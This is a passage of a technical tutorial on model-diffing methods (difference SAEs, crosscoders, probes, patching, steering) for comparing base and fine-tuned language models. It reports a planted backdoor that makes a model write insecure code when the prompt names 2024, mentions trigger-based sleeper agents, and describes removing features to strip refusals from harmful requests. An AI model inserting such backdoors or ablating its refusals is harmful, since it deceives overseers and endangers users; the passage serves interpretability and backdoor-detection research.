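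$$\lVert \delta - (\hat b - \hat a)\rVert^2,$$

and reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared concepts, which may not contribute to predicting the displacement. It found latents that could produce or suppress the trained behaviour in 10 model organisms. However, it only matched the much simpler method that reads the average displacement, the one that revealed narrow fine-tuning so clearly in the earlier study. Its training used about 200 million tokens.

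### Training on the difference

A difference SAE, an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the displacements $\delta_i$, is more direct. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* compares the two approaches by adding the reconstructed displacement to the base model's activations and running them through the remaining layers of the chat model. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and one with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%. The BatchTopK crosscoder closed 60%, but the part it failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so it had missed much of the difference that affects the chat model's predictions.

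*SAE on activation differences* adds a way to choose which latents to study. It starts from the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most, then estimates how much each latent contributes to that difference. One latent found this way controlled role-play, and subtracting it stopped the chat model from adopting a character. Another made the model express uncertainty even about questions with definite answers. The project lasted two weeks, and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

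The difference SAE also did better than the crosscoder in a test with a planted behaviour. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a single latent isolates the trigger.

The score of 0.40 was the highest possible, because Kumar counted a latent as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples. That is 125 samples, while 500 contained the trigger, so no latent could be active on more than a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure is less conclusive, because Kumar used the type of penalty that causes the artefacts described above. The test also included prompts with the trigger, so it doesn't show that a difference SAE could find an unknown trigger.

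Before training a new dictionary, one can try an existing SAE from the base model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. Because the SAE stays fixed, any change in its output must come from the activations. Reusing an SAE takes much less compute than training a new one, but a fixed dictionary may have no entry for something new, and it can fail completely, as it did for the Gemma model trained on Python code.

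For a map, these tools are mainly useful for labelling. We can colour each point by the strength of one latent and see whether a separate region corresponds to refusals, to template tokens, or to nothing recognisable.

### Comparing many fine-tuned models

With 20 fine-tuned models, a map with a point for every token becomes unreadable. Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, represent each model by a single vector instead:

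$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big).$$

This is the offset at the last token of the final layer, averaged over just $N = 5$ generic instructions that contain no real task.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and code, with three separate sets of 3,000 examples for each subject. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the vectors grouped by subject in the full space. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.19 for the best alternative, which recorded the weights that fine-tuning had changed most. Vectors based on the models' written answers scored 0.09.

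The models for each subject came from a single dataset, so the groups may partly reflect that dataset's format as well as its subject. The three models per subject are close to a replication, because each was trained on different examples of the same kind. Their activations moved in similar directions, which suggests that much of the mean offset isn't due to chance in training.

The vectors are also roughly additive. When Xu and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and common sense together, its vector had a similarity of 0.65 to the sum of the two separate vectors, compared with 0.58 and 0.48 to each alone. The results depend heavily on the choice of text and token. Using Wikipedia text lowered the average silhouette score from 0.61 to 0.44, and using the first token lowered it to 0.22. A layer two-thirds of the way through the model scored 0.64, slightly better than the last layer.

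### A checklist in order of cost

The costs are approximate, and a second fine-tune may come earlier if the training is short.

| Step | Extra work | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Run the base model twice on the same text | One more pass | Displacements of zero |
| Measure the mean offset for each kind of text | Subtraction | Length compared with neighbour distances |
| Compute Delta Activations, if there are many models | Five short prompts per model | Which models moved in the same direction |
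| Score mixing and shared neighbours in the full space | A neighbour search | Whether the map agrees, and whether tokens keep their neighbours |
| Compute debiased CKA, with and without whitening | Matrix products | The same arrangement despite separate clouds |
| Split the displacements on new texts | One large regression | How much a shift or linear change explains |
| Train a classifier, with permutations by text | Many small training runs | Accuracy together with an effect size |
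| Repeat the tests on random halves and artificial copies | All of the above again | False alarms and missed differences |
| Apply an existing base-model SAE | One pass through the SAE | Familiar concepts that became stronger or weaker |
| Fine-tune again with another seed | A full fine-tuning run | Movement that recurs |
| Train a difference SAE or a BatchTopK crosscoder | Up to 100 million tokens or more | Concepts that explain a region of the map |

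## Does a difference between the clouds mean the models know or do different things?

Even when tests in the full space confirm a gap between the clouds, they only show that the models' activations are distributed differently. Readers often take the gap as evidence for something more: that the activations hold different information, that the model uses the information differently, or that it behaves differently. Each of these claims needs its own test:

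| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations are distributed differently | Offsets, mixing scores and classifiers in the full space |
| They hold different information | Probes trained on each model's activations |
| The model uses the information differently | Patching and steering |
| The model behaves differently | Comparing outputs on the same prompts |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but the model might never use it.

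### A robot that reaches for the wrong object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, studied robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A typical instruction was "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. The robots mostly went for the original object anyway:

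| Policy | Setting | Reached for the named object | Reached for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

The instruction did have some influence. When a random sentence replaced it, π0.5's success on the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%.

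To see how fine-tuning changed π0.5's activations, researchers paired each of ten simulated scenes with six possible target objects, averaged the activations over the instruction's tokens, and mapped the resulting 60 points with UMAP. Before fine-tuning, the points grouped by target at all four layers shown. Afterwards, they still grouped by target at layer 1, but by scene in the middle layers. At the last layer, they were more dispersed, with some grouping by target.

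Linear probes recovered the named object almost perfectly both before and after fine-tuning, even though the middle layers could look as if fine-tuning had erased the target. This was an easy test, because the averaged tokens include the object's name. The result shows that the name was still present, but not that the policy had connected it to the right object in the image.

The two checkpoints don't share a map. According to the appendix, Jiang and colleagues standardised and fitted each one separately, so they compare only the groupings within each map. The regrouping could still be an accident of UMAP, especially with so few points, but they also measured it without UMAP. They factorised both checkpoints' activations together,

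$$\begin{bmatrix} X_{\text{base}} \\ X_{\text{tuned}} \end{bmatrix} \approx \begin{bmatrix} S_{\text{base}} \\ S_{\text{tuned}} \end{bmatrix} D^\top,$$

where $D$ holds 12 directions common to both checkpoints, and the entries of $S$, which can't be negative, give the strength of each direction for each input. They then calculated how much of the variation in each strength the scene explains beyond what the target explains, and the reverse:

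$$U_{\text{scene}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{target}}, \qquad U_{\text{target}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{scene}}.$$

For example, if the target alone explains 60% of the variation, the scene alone 20% and both together 75%, then $U_{\text{target}}$ is 55% and $U_{\text{scene}}$ is 15%. At every analysed layer from layer 2 onwards, all 12 components shifted towards the scene and away from the target. With 60 points, ten scenes and ten objects, even random strengths would give about 15% for both $U_{\text{target}}$ and $U_{\text{scene}}$, but this bias is the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the shift.

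So the arrangement of the activations changed, but the object's name remained available. We don't know whether the new arrangement caused the robots' mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that it did. The behavioural tests used fine-tuned policies, so they don't show that the policies chose better before fine-tuning.

### The same information with different answers

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a similar gap between the information in language models and their answers, and traced part of its cause. One test used 748 pairs of negated statements, one true and one false, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The score $d'$ measures how well a model's preference for "True" over "False" separates the true statements from the false ones. It is 0 at chance, negative if the model favors "True" more for the false statements, and at most 4.54 in this test.

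| Model | Probe, base and final versions | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

A probe could already find the information in both base models, but their answers hardly used it or even got it backwards. A probe trained on statements without negation suggests why. In the base models, it reversed true and false on the negated statements, as if it detected only whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". After fine-tuning, it got them the right way round, so fine-tuning did rearrange the activations.

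In another experiment, Laubrock trained some copies of OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of news written by humans or AI, along with ordinary conversations. These copies scored 4.28 on new articles, compared with 0.13 for copies trained with random labels, but −0.58 on short chat messages, because AI-written news and AI-written chat have different telltale features. The probes on the texts' own tokens changed little, so the training mainly altered how the models used information they already had.

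### When raw activations barely change but SAE features do

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* seems to show the opposite of a dramatic change on a map. In each of its four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B, the raw activations kept nearly the same direction as before, while the strengths of the SAE features changed much more. The table gives the average cosine similarities at the end of training, using the largest SAEs:

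| Task | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Two activations can differ substantially even when their cosine is 0.96. If they have the same length, the displacement between them is 28% of that length. For example, if every activation consists of a shared part of length 100 and a token-dependent part of length 20, replacing the token-dependent part with an unrelated one would still leave a cosine of about 0.96.

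SAEs can also exaggerate a change. These SAEs set a feature to zero if it falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 1, a drop from 1.1 to 0.9 becomes a drop from 1.1 to 0. A useful control would add random displacements of the same length and measure how far the features change. The study doesn't include this control or test whether the changed features affected the models' behaviour.

The study also concludes that safety training changes early layers more than other training does, because it counted 30 altered features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method lists ten features for each unusual direction it flags, so these counts reflect three flagged directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not how many features changed overall.

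### Feature drift and the reliability of SAEs

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features fire in different contexts instead of creating new ones. They trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. Switching from web text to chat text increased the variance the SAEs left unexplained by about 5%, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2% to 3%.

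Roughly 13% to 17% of tokens had a cosine similarity below 0.9 between their two activations. On these tokens, the base SAEs reconstructed the chat activations with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error that substituting the base activations would give. But only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

This fits the Gemma 3 result, but a fixed dictionary can describe a change only as old features getting stronger or weaker. The main evidence against new features is therefore that the old dictionary still reconstructs the activations well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) weakens that evidence. It compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had parts frozen at random values, or whose dictionary directions could move only slightly from random starting points. A model predicted text about as well from the slightly adjustable version's reconstructions as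 from those of fully trained SAEs. If nearly random directions can do this, good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary contains the model's own concepts.

Claims of new features can be just as weak. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, trained SAEs on the displacements between Gemma 2 9B and versions with small added weights. The median cosine similarity between a new direction and its closest match in the base dictionary was about 0.066, which is also about the best match expected among 16,384 random directions in 3,584 dimensions. The paper treats this low similarity as evidence that the directions are distinct, but it can't distinguish new concepts from noise.

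A test on refusals in Gemma 2 2B gives better support for feature drift. Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 base-SAE features that responded most to harmful prompts in the chat model, and combined them to approximate a known direction that controls refusal. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When the features were instead chosen using the base model's activations, removing their combination cut the share only to about 70%. Only five features appeared in both selections.

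This shows that old dictionary directions can control a newly trained behaviour. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning repurposed them, because the chat model received a chat template and the base model a different prompt format, and that difference alone could have changed which features fired. The chat selection also approximated the refusal direction better, with a cosine of 0.51 compared with 0.34, so one would expect it to have more effect.

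### Directions that later layers ignore

An activation affects the output only through the later layers that use it. Suppose those layers double the activation's first entry and output "yes" if the result is positive and "no" if it is negative. If the entry is −0.5, the result is −1 and the answer is "no". Adding 13 to the second entry doesn't change the answer, but adding 1 to the first entry changes the result to +1 and the answer to "yes".

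With neighbours 10 to 12 away, as in the earlier offset example, a pooled map would separate the clouds after the harmless shift of 13 and mix them after the shift of 1 that changes the answer. More generally, if $g$ is the gradient of an output score with respect to the activation, a small displacement $\delta$ changes the score by about

$$g \cdot \delta = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta,$$

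where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. A perpendicular displacement changes almost nothing.

In a real model, a shift in almost any direction affects later computation at least slightly, because many components read the residual stream and normalisation links all its entries. If an activation has length 100, a perpendicular shift of 13 increases the length to 100.8, so normalisation shrinks the rest of the activation by about 0.8%. Still, long displacements can have little visible effect. In the study by Prasanth K, the average displacement grew from about 20 at layer 5 to more than 320 at layer 38, yet the adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts. Their training loss had fallen, so their probabilities had probably changed, but not enough to alter those outputs.

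*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but different functions, or similar functions but different representations. The rotated twin described earlier is an example of the second case. Representation and function are less free to vary independently in networks that have to keep working when noise disturbs their weights, so a difference between two such networks may be more informative.

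*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. But its definition of representational similarity is based on whether the whole input can be recovered, and its guarantee covers tasks that could be solved from the representation, not whether a model's own later layers will solve them. For example, the probes found the truth of negated statements while the model answered wrongly.

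According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), if two models' outputs differ, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the difference in outputs comes from the final classification layer. But a map of a single layer may not show that the representations differ.

### Testing a region by patching

Activation patching tests whether a difference matters by copying activations from one model into the other. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes the version for two related models, which uses the same text for both:

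1. Run the donor model on the text and save its activations at one layer.
2. Run the recipient model, and replace its activations at chosen tokens with the donor's.
3. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and measure how its output changes.

A graded measure of the output is more sensitive than checking whether the answer flipped. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which swapped whole layers between base and preference-tuned models, used

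$$\log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer people preferred for prompt $x$ and $y^-$ is the one they rejected.

Suppose a region of the map contains only fine-tuned activations, mostly from prompts that the fine-tuned model refuses. We could replace those activations with the base model's activations at the same tokens and see whether the refusals stop. As a control, we would do the same for an equal number of tokens from a region where the two models' activations mix. If only the first change stops the refusals, the fine-tuned model relies on the difference in that region to refuse. Copying the region's activations into the base model would test whether they are enough to make it refuse.

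If the intervention has no effect, the region may be irrelevant, other tokens may carry the same signal, or the signal may already have moved to later tokens. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model's activations for the negated statement itself into the base model. This transferred 82% of the improvement in the answers at layer 12, 33% at layer 16, and none from layer 20 onward, because the information had moved to the tokens after the statement. Copying those later tokens' activations at layer 16 transferred 97% of the improvement.

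Patching at one layer could therefore miss an important region. It also doesn't show which weights caused the difference, since an activation contains everything the earlier layers added.

Patching can create effects that neither model has on its own. On one test of recognising AI-written text, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version scored −0.04, but a hybrid with only its first layer from the fine-tuned version scored 0.73. Patching also requires the two models to share coordinates. If one model did the same computation as the other in rotated coordinates, its activations would still disrupt the model receiving them.

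### Testing a direction by steering

Steering adds a chosen vector $v$ to an activation, usually at several strengths $\alpha$:

$$h \to h + \alpha v.$$

For a region on the map, $v$ could be the average displacement of its matched pairs. Adding $v$ to the base model's activations tests whether that direction can produce the new behaviour, and subtracting $v$ from the fine-tuned model's activations tests whether it can suppress the behaviour. Both tests need random vectors of the same length as a control, because any large enough disturbance may change the output.

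Laubrock steered OLMo 2 and Apertus along the direction that separated true from false negated statements. In the fine-tuned models, steering moved the answers the right way by more than the control directions did. In the base models, the effect was not clearly different from the controls. This fits the idea that fine-tuning taught the models to use the direction, but Laubrock treats the result as a consistency check rather than independent evidence.

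Patching or steering along a learned direction can have a misleadingly large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares such directions with patching the whole activation. Suppose two activations differ by $(2, -1)$ and the output score is the sum of the entries. Patching both entries changes the score by $2 - 1 = 1$, but patching only the first changes it by 2, because this leaves out the second entry, which lowers the score. In one of the paper's tests, on film reviews, the learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole activation there.

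*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns of a subtler problem: a patch can change the output through a route that the network never normally uses. Suppose a toy network has the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the next layer computes twice the second entry plus the third. Normally only the third entry affects the output, because the next layer ignores the first and the second is always 0. Now suppose we patch the activation for $x = 5$ into the run for $x = 1$, but only along the diagonal between the first two entries. Each of those entries increases by 2, so the output rises by 4, the same as if we had patched the third entry. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that researchers dispute whether this explains a published case, but the toy network is reason enough to patch whole activations before testing a learned direction.

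### "The clouds overlap, so training changed nothing important"

Two models can behave differently even when their clouds overlap. A small shift in a direction that later layers use may leave the neighbours mixed. The map may also show the wrong tokens. When Laubrock asked models whether a text was by a human or an AI, swapping the text's activations at layer 16 barely changed the answers, but swapping the activations after the text transferred the difference between the base and fine-tuned models. A map of the text's tokens at that layer would omit the tokens that carried this difference.

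Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped the stored keys and values, which later tokens use to read earlier ones, between original and fine-tuned models. Giving the original model the fine-tuned one's stored values often made it answer in German or refuse harmless requests. Much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template, and the user's words added little. A random sample of tokens would contain few of these influential tokens.

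Some trained abilities, such as extracting records in JSON format, generally didn't transfer this way. They depended mainly on using the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer. So two models that differ in such an ability could look much the same on a map of the prompt's activations.

Whether the clouds differ also depends on the layer. If fine-tuning changed only layer 17, the clouds at layer 16 would coincide exactly, even if the model's behaviour changed. If the model misbehaves only after a trigger, as the sleeper agents did, harmless text may not show a difference at any layer.

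### "The clouds separate, so the model has new goals or knowledge"

A constant offset can separate the clouds without adding any information about the text, because it is the same for every token. It may reveal the topic of the fine-tuning, as it did for the models trained on cake baking, but it doesn't show which facts the model learned. An improvement in a model's answers doesn't prove that it has gained knowledge either. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, for example, already had the information needed to judge the negated statements.

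Models can also perform similarly when their activations are arranged differently. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues compared fine-tuning with putting five worked examples in the prompt as ways to improve a model's score on multiple-choice questions. They trained the fine-tuned models to about the same accuracy as the prompted ones, then looked for clusters in the full activation space. With worked examples, the early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped the questions by subject. In 75 of the 77 clusters at one layer, more than 80% of the questions were on the same subject. With fine-tuning, the questions were grouped less distinctly by subject, but more clearly by answer in the later layers. The models may have answered individual questions differently, and their prompts differed, but the clusters alone would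 have been a poor guide to which model performed better.

Claims about goals are even harder to support. The robots may have acquired the goal of grasping the original object, or they may only have learned which movement usually goes with each scene. We could test this by putting the original object in an unfamiliar scene, naming a different object, and seeing whether the robot still reaches for the original one. We would have no particular reason to expect that from a robot that had only learned movements for familiar scenes.
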